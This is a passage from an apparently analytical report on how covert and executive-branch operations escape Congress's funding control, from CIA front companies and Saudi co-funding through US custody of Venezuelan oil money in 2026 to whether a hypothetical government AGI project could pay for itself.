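Other covert operations used money that Congress had not appropriated. For decades the CIA owned airlines and an insurance business that earned their own income, and Saudi Arabia later shared the cost of the agency's arming of rebels in Afghanistan and Syria. Congress accepted most of these arrangements, and their details help show what was unusual about the Contra operation.

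### How the CIA's companies worked

A proprietary is an apparently ordinary business that an intelligence agency secretly owns. The fullest public account of the CIA's proprietaries is in the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the report of a Senate investigation led by Frank Church. Most were tiny. Some were little more than a name and a bank account, set up so that a CIA officer abroad could claim to have an employer. A few did real business, and the largest of these was Air America.

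The American general Claire Chennault and Whiting Willauer founded the airline in China after the Second World War, according to the CIA. It was short of money in 1949, and the agency paid it about $750,000 in advance for flights. When the owners ran out of money again in 1950, the CIA bought the company, partly to keep its planes from the Chinese Communists. The State Department agreed to the purchase on the understanding that the agency would sell the airline as soon as it could, but the CIA kept it for about 25 years.

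Air America flew supplies for the CIA's wars in Asia, but its crews and planes sat idle between wars. At first the agency covered the losses with a subsidy of up to $1.2 million a year. From about 1958 the airline and its sister companies made money, much of it from other parts of the US government. They serviced Air Force planes in Taiwan and carried rice in Laos for the US foreign aid agency. The CIA also set up an office on Okinawa that looked like a military unit and paid the airline to keep planes on standby. At their peak, the companies employed more than 8,000 people.

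The profit on the Air Force maintenance work was over 40 percent, so the Air Force was in effect using its own appropriation to subsidize a CIA airline. A federal board could normally reclaim excessive profits from government contractors, but the CIA obtained an exemption because it feared that the board's staff would discover who owned the company. It then voluntarily repaid part of the profit.

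In 1960 the Defense Department began requiring airlines that bid for military transport contracts to hold a civil aviation certificate. Air America had none and could not get one without public hearings, so the CIA paid $307,506 for Southern Air Transport, a small Miami airline that already had one. Southern Air Transport would win the contracts, and Air America would share the revenue by supplying planes, crews and maintenance.

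The CIA sold Southern Air Transport on December 31, 1973, to its former owner, who had stayed on as its nominal president. He paid $2.145 million for the company and $3.125 million to settle its debt to Air America. A rival airline had offered about $2 million more, but the CIA feared difficult public hearings and did not want to confirm that it owned the company. To prevent a windfall, the contract entitled the agency to any profit the buyer made by selling assets within a year. Almost immediately, the airline bought a cargo plane from Air America under an existing option and resold it at a $1.2 million profit, which an arbitrator awarded to Air America. Southern Air Transport was no longer a CIA company when it later flew arms for the Enterprise.

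The CIA started its insurance business after four airmen died in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the agency had to improvise support for their families. In 1962 it put $4 million into a group of insurance companies, most of them abroad, which could pay pensions and death benefits without revealing where the money came from. The companies invested their funds in bonds, bank deposits and shares. By the mid-1970s they had more than $30 million in assets, including about $9 million in retained earnings, and in 1974 they made a profit of more than $1.5 million.

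Congress did not learn how large the insurance business was until it had been operating for some time. Lawrence Houston, the CIA's former chief lawyer, denied that the agency had deliberately hidden it and testified that "we just didn't get to it." The companies had also bought property and passed on money for some covert operations. The CIA's inspector general criticized this in 1970, mainly because it might expose the insurance work.

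### What happened to the profits

The Church Committee put the proprietaries' gross income at $1.6 billion, nearly half of it from outside the CIA. The sixteen largest companies had combined profits of only $50 million between 1947 and 1975, or less than $2 million a year. The Enterprise's surplus on the 1986 missile sales was about a third of that total, before adjusting for inflation. Air America earned its income by flying and repairing planes, whereas the Enterprise sold government property at several times what it paid.

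The CIA let its companies keep their earnings. In 1958 its general counsel advised that the companies did not have to send profits to the Treasury if they used the money for proper company purposes. The agency compared them to government corporations, which could finance themselves from their own revenue unless a law prohibited it. On this view, a company that spent its own earnings was not illegally augmenting the CIA's appropriation. But Congress had created the ordinary government corporations by law, and it did not know that some of the CIA's companies existed.

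When a CIA company closed or had money to spare, it returned the money to the agency. The agency treated this as a refund of what it had spent on the company and sent only the excess to the Treasury. It sometimes moved the returned money into its Reserve for Contingencies, where it could later pay for other operations. A new legal opinion ended this practice in February 1975 by requiring all returned money to go to the Treasury.

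The committee concluded that the proprietaries were not a "back door" for funding covert operations. The modest profits support that conclusion, but Congress had no reliable way to check for itself. The companies hardly appeared in the CIA's budget, and the agency could start a small one without mentioning it there. GAO had never audited them, and the CIA had sometimes refused to give its own inspector general information about them.

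The committee recommended a yearly report to Congress on every proprietary and a statute requiring surplus money to go to the Treasury. It still worried that a president or CIA director might use the profits for "a small-scale, high-risk covert project" outside the regular appropriation. North did something similar ten years later, but the CIA did not own the companies he used, so tighter controls on proprietaries would not have applied to them.

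### The 1991 law on military cover companies

In 1991 Congress set rules for companies that the Defense Department uses as cover, in the same act that revised the rules on covert action. Those rules are now sections 431 to 437 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code.

Suppose the Defense Department sets up a small shipping firm abroad so that an intelligence officer can pose as its manager. The Secretary of Defense must authorize the firm after coordinating with the director of the CIA. If the firm does any work in the United States, the department must also coordinate with the FBI. If the firm earns $300,000 in a year and has $200,000 in necessary and reasonable expenses, it may pay those expenses from its earnings. The remaining $100,000 must go to the Treasury, and the department may not spend it on another operation.

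An office within the Defense Department must audit the firm's finances at least once a year and report to the defense and intelligence committees of Congress by December 31. This is better than what the Church Committee found at the CIA, although the auditors still work for the official who approved the firm. The secretary can also waive laws on how agencies are run if obeying them would create an unacceptable risk of exposing an operation.

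Section 435 of the U.S. Code generally bars the firms from doing business inside the United States to supply the Defense Department, so a domestic firm could not depend on military contracts as Southern Air Transport did. The law covers only firms that protect intelligence collection, which would exclude a company set up to arm rebels. *Revision of Secretary of Defense Authority to Engage in Commercial Activities* (2012), a draft amendment posted by the Federation of American Scientists, would have extended the law to military operations, but the current text does not include that change.

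The department may not start any new commercial activity under the law after December 31, 2028. The original deadline was in 1995, and Congress has extended it eleven times. Congress can stop new cover companies by letting the deadline pass, whereas under the Boland Amendments it had to pass a new ban each year to keep money from the Contras.

### Saudi money in Afghanistan

The CIA's program to aid rebels in Afghanistan began with presidential findings in July 1979, one of which allowed $695,000 for propaganda, cash and nonlethal supplies. President Jimmy Carter approved weapons that December, days after Soviet troops invaded, and in February 1980 his administration authorized a further sum, which Saudi Arabia was to match. In the 1980 *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Spiers told the secretary of state that Congress had received notice of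 every finding. House subcommittees on intelligence and appropriations had also held hearings. Spiers did not record whether the notices mentioned the Saudi share.

Late in 1980 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, requested $80 million for the Afghan program for fiscal 1981, to be split equally with Saudi Arabia. According to a note to Turner in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner*, a White House official had already agreed to raise the program's ceiling if other countries contributed. MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) cites lower outside estimates of the American share in the early 1980s, $20 million to $30 million a year compared with the $40 million Turner requested.

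The program grew under Reagan. In *We Support Some, They Support Some*, a chapter of a history of US-Saudi relations, Bronson puts the combined US and Saudi total for 1981 at $120 million, 50 percent more than Turner had requested, perhaps because the budget rose later in the year. Bronson writes that the American share alone reached $250 million by late 1984 and $600 million in 1986, and that Saudi Arabia matched both amounts.

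While the House was trying to end aid to the Contras, members of both parties pressed the CIA to spend more in Afghanistan. Saudi Arabia's agreement to match American funding helped them. In 1984 Casey persuaded the Saudis to raise their contribution for the next year from $75 million to $100 million, then worked with his supporters in Congress to obtain a similar increase in American money. The Saudi contribution gave Congress a reason to appropriate more for Afghanistan, whereas in Nicaragua Saudi money replaced funds that Congress had refused.

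The Saudi money went through a Swiss bank account run by the CIA, according to *Saudi Arabia, the CIA and the arming of Syrian rebels*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 law that barred the CIA's director from accepting gifts for operations. If money becomes public when American officials control it, the Saudi half also needed authority from Congress. The CIA may have regarded the money as a partner's share of a joint operation rather than a gift. It could also cite the CIA Act of 1949, which lets it spend sums available "by appropriation or otherwise." Members of Congress who wanted a bigger war had little reason to question whether the arrangement was legal.

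The head of the CIA's Afghan task force recalled that the Saudis never called to ask where the money was going, and Bronson reports that the agency was happy with funds that required "literally, no oversight." But the Saudis did influence which Afghans gained power. They required the Islamic parties to unite as a condition of aid, and their pressure led to the formation of a seventh rebel party around Abdul Rasul Sayyaf, a hard-line Islamist with almost no following in Afghanistan.

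Pakistan had more direct control. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, later said Saudi and American money bought the weapons and Pakistan delivered them to the rebels. Pakistan's intelligence service gave half of the arms it handled to Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who was strongly anti-American. Private Arab donors favored the same hard-line parties as the Saudi government, and by the end of the war they were sending $20 million to $25 million a month. Congress had approved the war and paid for half of the official program, but it had little say over who received the weapons.

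### Saudi money in Syria

In the spring of 2013 President Barack Obama authorized the CIA to arm rebels fighting the Syrian government. Saudi Arabia and Qatar had been sending them weapons for more than a year, and Obama acted partly to gain some control over the supply. Under the program, code-named Timber Sycamore, the CIA led the training while Saudi Arabia provided money and weapons, including antitank missiles. Officials had not disclosed the Saudi sum by early 2016, but The Irish Times calls it by far the largest foreign contribution to the program, whose total cost was estimated at several billion dollars.

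The Saudis expected more in return than they had in Afghanistan. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, said they wanted "a seat at the table" and a say in the agenda. The article also suggests that the intelligence partnership helps explain why Washington was reluctant to criticize Saudi Arabia over human rights. That is plausible, but the United States had other reasons, including Saudi oil and cooperation against al-Qaeda, so the effect of the Saudi money for Syria is impossible to isolate.

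The House Intelligence Committee knew about the program and used its control of the budget. In December 2014 it held up the administration's request for another $300 million, according to SBS's *Syrian Rebels Losers Again, This Time in Washington*. The following June, Miller and DeYoung reported in *Secret CIA effort in Syria faces large funding cut* that the committee had voted unanimously to cut as much as 20 percent from the program, which cost nearly $1 billion a year. Members of both parties doubted that the strategy was working. A 20 percent cut would have been almost $200 million. A rich ally could have replaced that money, but it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia did.

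President Donald Trump, not Congress, ended the program in mid-2017 on the advice of his CIA director, Mike Pompeo. By then Russian bombing had left the rebel army "a shell," according to UNE's *Behind the Sudden Death of a $1 Billion Secret C.I.A. War in Syria* (2019), another reprinted New York Times article.

The Pentagon openly ran a separate program in Syria to train rebels to fight the Islamic State. Congress allowed it up to $500 million for fiscal 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Train and Equip Program for Syria* explains that the program could also take foreign contributions if the congressional defense committees approved. Under the same rule, McFarlane and North would have needed the committees' approval before using Saudi money, and after the House vote of April 1985 they would almost certainly not have received it.

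### How these cases differ from Iran-Contra

| Case | Did Congress know? | Had it approved? | Who held the surplus? | Would refusing funds have ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA proprietaries | Partly, and often late | In general terms, by funding the CIA | The companies and the CIA; returns went to the Treasury from 1975 | Probably |
| Military cover companies | Yes, through yearly audits | Yes, by statute | The Treasury | Probably |
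| Afghanistan | Yes | Yes | The CIA, until it passed money to Pakistan | The American half |
| Syria | Yes, through its intelligence committees | Yes, in secret budgets | Not publicly known | The CIA's part |
| Contra operation | No | No, it had banned the spending | Secord and Hakim's companies | No |

Other covert operations shared several features of the Contra operation. Congress learned late about the CIA's insurance business, Air America's companies kept their profits, and the Afghan program used at least as much Saudi money in fiscal 1981 alone as the Contras ever received. But Congress had voted money for the wars in Afghanistan and Syria that the Saudis were helping to fund, while it had voted to stop funding the war in Nicaragua.

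Ownership of the Enterprise's surplus was also unusual. A government that secretly owns a company can at least close it and collect what is left, even if Congress knows nothing about the company. The CIA could order Air America to sell its planes and return the proceeds, and when the buyer of Southern Air Transport made a quick profit, the agency recovered it. But the United States had to ask Switzerland to freeze the Enterprise's accounts because Hakim legally controlled them.

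It is harder to judge whether a refusal of funds would have stopped the other operations, because Congress never fully refused. The proprietaries probably could not have survived for long. Much of their outside income came from agencies that Congress also funded, and their average yearly profit was little more than Air America's largest subsidy in the early 1950s. In Afghanistan, a refusal would have ended American spending, and the Saudis, who had agreed to match it, would have lost their reason to pay an equal share. But Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had their own reasons to oppose the Soviet Union and might have continued on a smaller scale. The Gulf states had armed Syrian rebels before the CIA did and could have continued without it.

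Allies had already taken over some work that the CIA could not do. In the late 1970s, after Congress restricted the agency, Saudi Arabia joined Egypt, Morocco and France in a group called the Safari Club, which ran covert operations in Africa. Prince Turki said in 2002 that the group had acted when the United States "was not able to do that." Bronson writes that Casey later urged American officials to explore foreign funding when restrictions at home threatened an operation. If allies run an operation themselves, as the Safari Club did, no American official spends the money, so Congress's control over appropriations does not apply.

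## Venezuelan oil revenue under United States control in 2026

In the first nine months of 2026, the Trump administration took in more than $12 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil and decided how Venezuela could use it. Congress had appropriated none of this money. Before adjusting for inflation, the sum was more than 250 times what passed through the Enterprise. But the administration announced what it was doing, and no known statute like Boland II forbids it. The legal dispute is over whether the money is American revenue, in which case the rules on deposits and appropriations apply, or Venezuela's money in United States custody, in which case they may not.

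### From Qatar to the Treasury

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with the Trump administration's support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026), President Trump reportedly warned that she would face worse consequences than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Her government then accepted US control of its oil sales and the proceeds.

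Venezuela had been storing oil it could not export because of an American embargo. Two trading firms, Vitol and Trafigura, bought the first shipments for an estimated $500 million, and the money went to an account in Qatar that the United States supervised. About $300 million had reached banks in Venezuela by the end of January. In February the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the rest had too, and that the administration would use US Treasury accounts from then on.

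In the Lawfare analysis *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plans for Venezuela's Oil Revenue*, Anderson and Zerden (2026) found a more ordinary explanation for the detour through Qatar, which had looked suspicious partly because Qatar had recently given Trump a luxury jet. Venezuela owed more than $150 billion, and its creditors could ask American courts to seize any of its property in the United States, so the oil money was safer abroad. On January 9 Trump signed Executive Order 14373, which barred such seizures of the oil money. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over foreign transactions in a national emergency.

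The order could not stop Americans who had won damages for terrorism, because a 2002 law lets them collect from assets the government has frozen under its emergency powers. Courts had already let people with judgments against the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, collect from Venezuela's state oil company on the theory that Maduro's government had helped the rebels, but those courts could not reach money held in Qatar.

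In January it was also unclear who could give instructions about Venezuelan money in an American account, because the United States still recognized the National Assembly elected in 2015 as Venezuela's legitimate authority while Rodríguez controlled the country. Anderson and Zerden judged Qatar a reasonable short-term place to hold the money because it appeared never to have withdrawn recognition from Maduro's government and had held Iranian oil money under American supervision in 2023.

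On January 29 the Treasury Department let American companies trade in Venezuelan oil despite US sanctions, provided their payments went through the system in Trump's order. The administration could therefore direct oil money into its accounts by deciding which sales to permit, without asking Congress for a tax or an appropriation.

### Whose money it is

The administration has described the money in ways that are hard to reconcile. When Trump announced the sales on January 6, he said the proceeds would be "controlled by me, as President of the United States." The next day, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) promised to spend them for the American and Venezuelan peoples "at the discretion of the U.S. government." On January 9, *Executive Order 14373* (2026) declared that the money belonged to the Venezuelan government and that the United States would hold it "solely in a custodial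 and governmental capacity."

Suppose a refinery pays $100 million for a cargo of Venezuelan oil. Under the order's theory, the Treasury holds that $100 million much as a lawyer holds a client's money. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act would not apply, because it covers money that officials receive for the United States, and returning the money to Venezuela would not require an appropriation. If the $100 million were American revenue, it would belong in the Treasury's general funds, and spending it on a hospital in Caracas without an appropriation would violate the Antideficiency Act.

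The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised both statutes in response to Trump's claim of personal control. It noted that the administration might avoid them if the Treasury treated the proceeds as frozen Venezuelan property and "spent" them by licensing particular transfers, so that no federal money changed hands. The order takes a similar approach. Cato still worried that licensing could become a budget process inside the executive branch, with no committee hearings and no limits set by Congress. That worry has some force because the $50 million Congress appropriated for democracy programs in Venezuela for fiscal 2026 was less than half of 1 percent of the oil money the administration controlled.

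The claim that the United States held the oil money in custody is much stronger than any similar claim North could have made about the missile money, because the oil was Venezuela's, whereas North directed the proceeds of American weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also testified that Rodríguez's government had agreed in writing to the sales and to the deposits in Qatar. It agreed under heavy pressure, but the pressure bears more on whether the United States treated Venezuela fairly than on whether the money became American.

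The administration's case is weakest on how much control it kept over the money. Under the order, the secretary of state decides the purposes of spending on Venezuela's behalf, and the Treasury must follow his instructions. Venezuela has agreed to submit monthly budget requests for the State Department's approval. This discretion would count against the administration under the Justice Department's 1980 advice on polluters, although that advice concerned a debt to the United States and Venezuela was not paying one.

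A custodian can refuse improper payments, but one who chose projects to suit himself would be acting more like an owner, so how the money is used probably matters more than what the account is called. Paying Venezuela's debts for vaccines fits the order's theory. Reimbursing the Pentagon for capturing Maduro would not, because it would add outside money to an American agency's budget. Trump raised this possibility in July when he suggested that the funds had paid for the intervention "many times over," according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Escalates Investigation into Trump Administration Venezuelan Oil Management* (2026).

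Anderson and Zerden found two further problems even if the money is Venezuela's. First, the funds do not clearly fit any of the trusts that Congress has authorized the Treasury to maintain. Second, the order cites only emergency powers as its statutory basis, which let a president freeze foreign property but, outside wartime, do not clearly let him transfer it to somebody else. Rubio insisted that the United States was not at war with Venezuela. Spending the money therefore seemed to require the consent of whoever could lawfully act for Venezuela, which in January meant both Rodríguez and the 2015 assembly. That consent has probably become easier to obtain, since the United States had restored diplomatic relations with Rodríguez's government by June.

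The closest precedent had more safeguards. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush used the same emergency law to shield Iraq's oil revenue from creditors. Iraq's central bank controlled the accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the protection depended on independent monitoring and audits. Trump's order instead puts the money in Treasury accounts and requires no audit. It authorizes periodic reports to Congress on the national emergency but does not require them to account for the oil money.

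### The dispute over the figures

For most of 2026 neither Congress nor the public had a full account of the money. The figures that emerged measured different things:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April | State Department official | About $3 billion paid out to Venezuela |
| June | Council on Foreign Relations | About $8 billion in oil exports from January to April |
| July | Trump | More than $13 billion collected |
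| November | KPMG | $12.26 billion received from January to September |

*The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, based its estimate on tanker movements and reported discounts on the oil. It also noted that the State Department official who testified in April did not know how much was left in the Treasury accounts.

Officials became less definite about the promised audit. In April the State Department said it had hired the accounting firm KPMG to conduct one every quarter, and in early June Rubio promised to share the results with Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, by July 14 a senior official was describing KPMG's work as "monitoring" and no longer called it a formal audit. On August 4 Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked the Treasury, State and Energy departments for more information.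 They had answered his first letters, sent in February, but he was still asking where the money had gone.

The State Department released KPMG's report on November 12, after the press had described it as confidential. KPMG reported that sales of oil, with small amounts of gold, minerals and fertilizer, had brought in $12.26 billion, according to Lee and Goodman's Associated Press article *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026). The United States had returned almost 99 percent of it, and $168.6 million remained in the account on September 30. The Rio Times' *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash* (2026) puts the returned sum at $12.11 billion. The returned and remaining amounts add up to slightly more than the receipts, perhaps because the account earned interest.

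Most of the money reached individuals and businesses in Venezuela through currency transactions with commercial banks there. About $133 million went directly to suppliers of goods and services that the Venezuelan government needed, including nearly $24 million for dialysis and coal-mining equipment, $8.7 million for vaccine debts and $5 million for the Miami-based law firm Greenberg Traurig.

If KPMG's figures are right, the account did not cover the cost of the American intervention, because almost all the money went back to Venezuela or to its suppliers. That supports the administration's claim that it held the money in custody. The report gives less information about who benefited inside Venezuela, where the officials who had served Maduro largely remained in power. KPMG also blacked out the names of the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold, so outsiders cannot check whether they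 paid a fair price. Lee and Goodman point out that the buyers had to pass American sanctions and money-laundering checks, and that Venezuela's oil money had faced little scrutiny before.

The total is also lower than earlier figures would suggest. The $13 billion that Trump cited in July was more than KPMG counted by the end of September. He may have exaggerated or included sales that buyers had not yet paid for. The Council on Foreign Relations put April's exports alone at $3.7 billion. At that rate, exports would have been worth more than $26 billion by the end of September, over twice what the account received. Oil prices may have fallen, the April estimate may have been too high, and foreign companies that produce oil in Venezuela may have kept part of the proceeds, so the gap does not mean that money is missing. Only a fuller accounting, with volumes and prices for each sale, could explain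 it.

In early December, officials at Citibank and Erebor, a digital bank, worried that transactions they had processed for the Treasury fund might have broken rules against money laundering, according to *Banks fear potential money laundering amid US transactions with Venezuela* (Klawans, 2026). The banks' compliance staff had raised concerns, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had issued warnings. Two senators wrote to several financial institutions asking for information. The Treasury denied wrongdoing.

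### The 35 percent stake in an oil company

On August 28 Trump announced another deal, which he said gave the United States majority control of more than 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil. The White House published a fact sheet three days later. The deal centers on North American Blue Energy Partners, a private company controlled by the Venezuelan businessman Alejandro Betancourt. According to OPB's *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal* (2026), the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital would own 35 percent of the company, and the State Department would arrange purchases of up to 20 percent of its output at cost. CSIS's *Understanding the Implications of the U.S.-Venezuela Oil Deal* specifies that the stake is in the company's parent company.

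Euronews' *Trump vows US will take all of Venezuela's oil* (2026) reported that the White House valued the stake at up to hundreds of billions of dollars and said it would cost taxpayers nothing. Analysts at the research firm ClearView, quoted by S&P Global, said the White House would need substantial funding unless a company granted the shares free. They saw "little room for bipartisan agreement" on including that funding in an annual appropriations bill. The administration avoided having to ask Congress for the money by taking shares in exchange for including the company in the deal.

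The custody theory does not cover this deal, because the Pentagon would own the shares for the United States. Any dividends would be American revenue subject to the Miscellaneous Receipts Act. The shares are not money, so the Act would probably not apply until they paid dividends or someone sold them.

The right to buy oil at cost could produce a surplus, much as North's mark-up on the missiles did. If the company pumped 500,000 barrels a day at a cost of $30 each and oil sold for $80, the government could buy 100,000 barrels a day and resell them at a profit of $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. It would need an appropriation to buy the oil. If it instead let a trading firm buy and resell the oil, and directed what the firm did with the profit, it would be repeating the Energy Department's uranium arrangement.

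No such profit is likely soon. Brown, Davis and Rotella (2026), in *The Secret Terms of Trump's Venezuelan Oil Deal*, a ProPublica investigation, reported that the company could take many years to produce a significant amount of oil for the United States. They reviewed the unpublished 18-page agreement, which Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed. Some of the investors could remain anonymous behind a parent company in Barbados. Betancourt has faced money-laundering investigations in three countries. According to IntelliNews' *Pentagon takes stake in Venezuelan oil venture* (2026), he denies the allegations that led to two arrests in Britain.

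The agreement is also meant to stop future American presidents and Venezuelan leaders from changing or dismantling the company. A small group, mostly chosen by the Trump administration, would have long-term control. A later president might find it hard to close the company and collect what was left, as the CIA could with Air America, even though the United States would be a major owner.

### What the new Congress can do

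Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They had promised to investigate the oil company deal if they regained the majority, according to Semafor's *Venezuela oil deal needs transparency to last*. They already know which departments run the accounts, roughly how much money has passed through them and which firm examined the books, which is far more than Congress knew about the Contras in 1985. They can demand the names of the buyers and the full oil agreement. Mattler (2026) argues in *How Will Congress and the Public Learn the Details* that Congress can compel disclosure if the administration refuses.

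By August 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws. One bill would have the head of GAO audit American agreements with Venezuela, which would give Congress an auditor that the State Department had not hired. A spending bill that the House passed in July would require a report on the oil money, to ensure that the money benefits Venezuelans. The bill would also bar using its funds to lift sanctions on Venezuela until the secretary of state certifies that the country has held free and fair elections.

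Refusing appropriations would do less to stop the oil payments than to stop an ordinary program, because the money comes from oil buyers. Congress could still withhold money for the salaries and office costs of the officials who approve the payments, as Boland thought his amendment did for the Contra operation. It could also pass a law that requires audits, limits what officials may approve, or sends the money to an independent trustee. Any of these would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

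## Whether a government AGI project could pay for itself

A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, could pose the same difficulty for Congress as the Venezuelan oil money. The project is hypothetical, but companies already sell access to less capable AI for tens of billions of dollars a year, so a government that built something better would have a valuable product. The argument that such a project could escape Congress's control runs as follows:

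1. A refusal of funds stops a project only if the project needs the money.
2. An AGI project would make something that sells.
3. If the project kept what it earned, it might eventually need little or nothing from Congress.
4. Congress could then refuse to fund the project, and the work would continue.

The majority on the Iran-Contra committees relied on the first step when it warned that a president could raise money abroad if Congress refused to provide it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar support the second by estimating that highly advanced AI could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. The last two steps are inferences from that estimate and from the earlier cases. The third is the weakest, because the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an agency to send its earnings to the Treasury. To use its earnings, the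 project would need an exemption from Congress, a company that could lawfully hold the money, or officials willing to break the law.

In his influential 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that Congress would pay for a government AGI project. In the chapter "IV. The Project," he predicted that some form of the project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power," much as it had voted trillions within weeks for Covid in 2020. He thought Congress would probably have to be involved because of the sums and to provide checks and balances. He also expected AI to earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, but he thought this income would help get Washington's attention and did not treat it as a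 way to pay for the project.

Private investors can now finance AI development on a scale that Aschenbrenner thought would require Congress, although they expect a return. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service study, puts projected AI-related investment for 2026 at more than $1 trillion worldwide and nearly $600 billion in the United States.

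### How long a project could survive a refusal

Let C be the project's yearly cost, R its own yearly income and S its reserves. If Congress refuses all funds, the project must cover the gap, C − R, from its reserves, which last S/(C − R) years. If R is at least C, the reserves never run out.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the project costs $100 billion a year and has $50 billion in reserve.

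| Own income per year | Yearly gap | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion | 6 months |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 1 year |
| $80 billion | $20 billion | 2.5 years |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | 5 years |
| $100 billion or more | None | Never |

The first $50 billion of income keeps the project running for only six more months, but the next $40 billion adds another four years. Congress could therefore lose most of its leverage well before the project breaks even, and a new president might take office before a refusal to fund it had any effect.

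The project would also need to last only until it succeeded or Congress changed its mind. The Contras' backers needed outside money for only about two years. If the AGI project were a year from its goal, $50 billion in income and $50 billion in reserves would be enough.

The formula assumes that costs and income stay the same, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose the project starts with annual costs of $100 billion and income of $50 billion. If income doubles every year while costs grow by half, the project loses $50 billion in each of the first two years and $25 billion in the third, then makes a profit in the fourth. Reserves of $125 billion would cover these losses. If costs instead double every year while income grows by half, the same reserves run out about seven months into the second year.

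If Congress refused to fund the project, its managers could cut costs. If $60 billion of the $100 billion annual cost goes toward developing the next model and $40 billion toward running the current one, a project with $50 billion in annual income could stop development and make $10 billion a year. Congress would have halted the pursuit of AGI, which may be what it wanted, but the project would stay open and keep the AI it had already built.

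### What AI companies earn and spend

Developing the most capable AI still costs more than it earns. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, as struggling to turn a profit, with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and hundreds of billions of investors' money going to computers and energy.

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so its costs on that measure were about $20.9 billion. At that rate, annual costs (C) would be about $84 billion and annual revenue (R) $40 billion, leaving a gap of about $44 billion. A government project with these finances and $44 billion in reserve would run out of money in a year, or in a little over six months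 if it had no income.

These figures are the best reason to doubt that a government project could soon pay for itself. A government agency would also find it harder than OpenAI to cover the gap between its income and costs. OpenAI can sell shares to investors, but an agency has none to sell, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow on the credit of the United States. A company that the government only partly owned could still raise private money, so it could avoid Congress more easily than an agency with the same income and costs.

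The trend is less clear. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was almost triple that of a year earlier. But its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI's finances also may not predict those of a project that reaches AGI. If AI could do most paid intellectual work, AI revenue could far exceed today's, but competitors with similar systems might force prices down.

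### Where the money could come from

The most obvious source of income would be selling access to the AI, as companies do now, but secrecy would limit these sales. Forethought expects that developers would probably withhold their most powerful capabilities for military research and hacking, and delay the release of less dangerous ones. The project might therefore sell an older or restricted model while keeping its best one for the government.

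Other government departments could be among a government AGI project's best customers, as they were for the CIA's Air America. If Congress refused to fund the project but gave every department a budget for AI services, those departments could keep it running by buying from it. Under the Economy Act they would pay only the project's costs, but it could survive without a profit. To cut off its funding, Congress would have to ban these purchases as well.

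The government can also charge companies for permission. Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. On $10 billion of sales, that would be $1.5 billion. An AGI project could similarly license its technology to companies for a share of their revenue. This income would require few staff and no sales operation, but by default it too would belong to the Treasury.

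Trading on financial markets would be easier to hide. An AI that predicted prices better than other traders could earn money through ordinary brokerage accounts, and the CIA's secret insurance companies invested in bonds and shares in the 1960s. But a 20 percent return on $10 billion is $2 billion, a small part of a $44 billion gap. Larger trades would move prices against the project and attract regulators' attention. Trading could pay for a covert operation the size of the Contra war much more easily than for AGI.

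Foreign governments have money and a reason to contribute. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning sovereign wealth funds (state-run investment funds) focused on AI. A partner could pay cash or build data centers on its own land, and it would probably want access to the AI in return. Saudi Arabia gained some influence over the Afghan and Syrian wars by sharing their cost. Partial control of an AGI project would be worth much more, so the president might be giving a foreign state the leverage that Congress had lost.

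Donated computing would narrow the gap by lowering the project's costs. A company that let the project use $20 billion of computing would reduce a $44 billion gap to $24 billion. Stith's principles would require Congress's permission for such a gift, but the company might describe it as a free service. An ordinary volunteer needs an office and a computer, but an AI company could supply both the AI workers and the data center they run in, which would leave Congress almost nothing to refuse to fund.

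### The 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies

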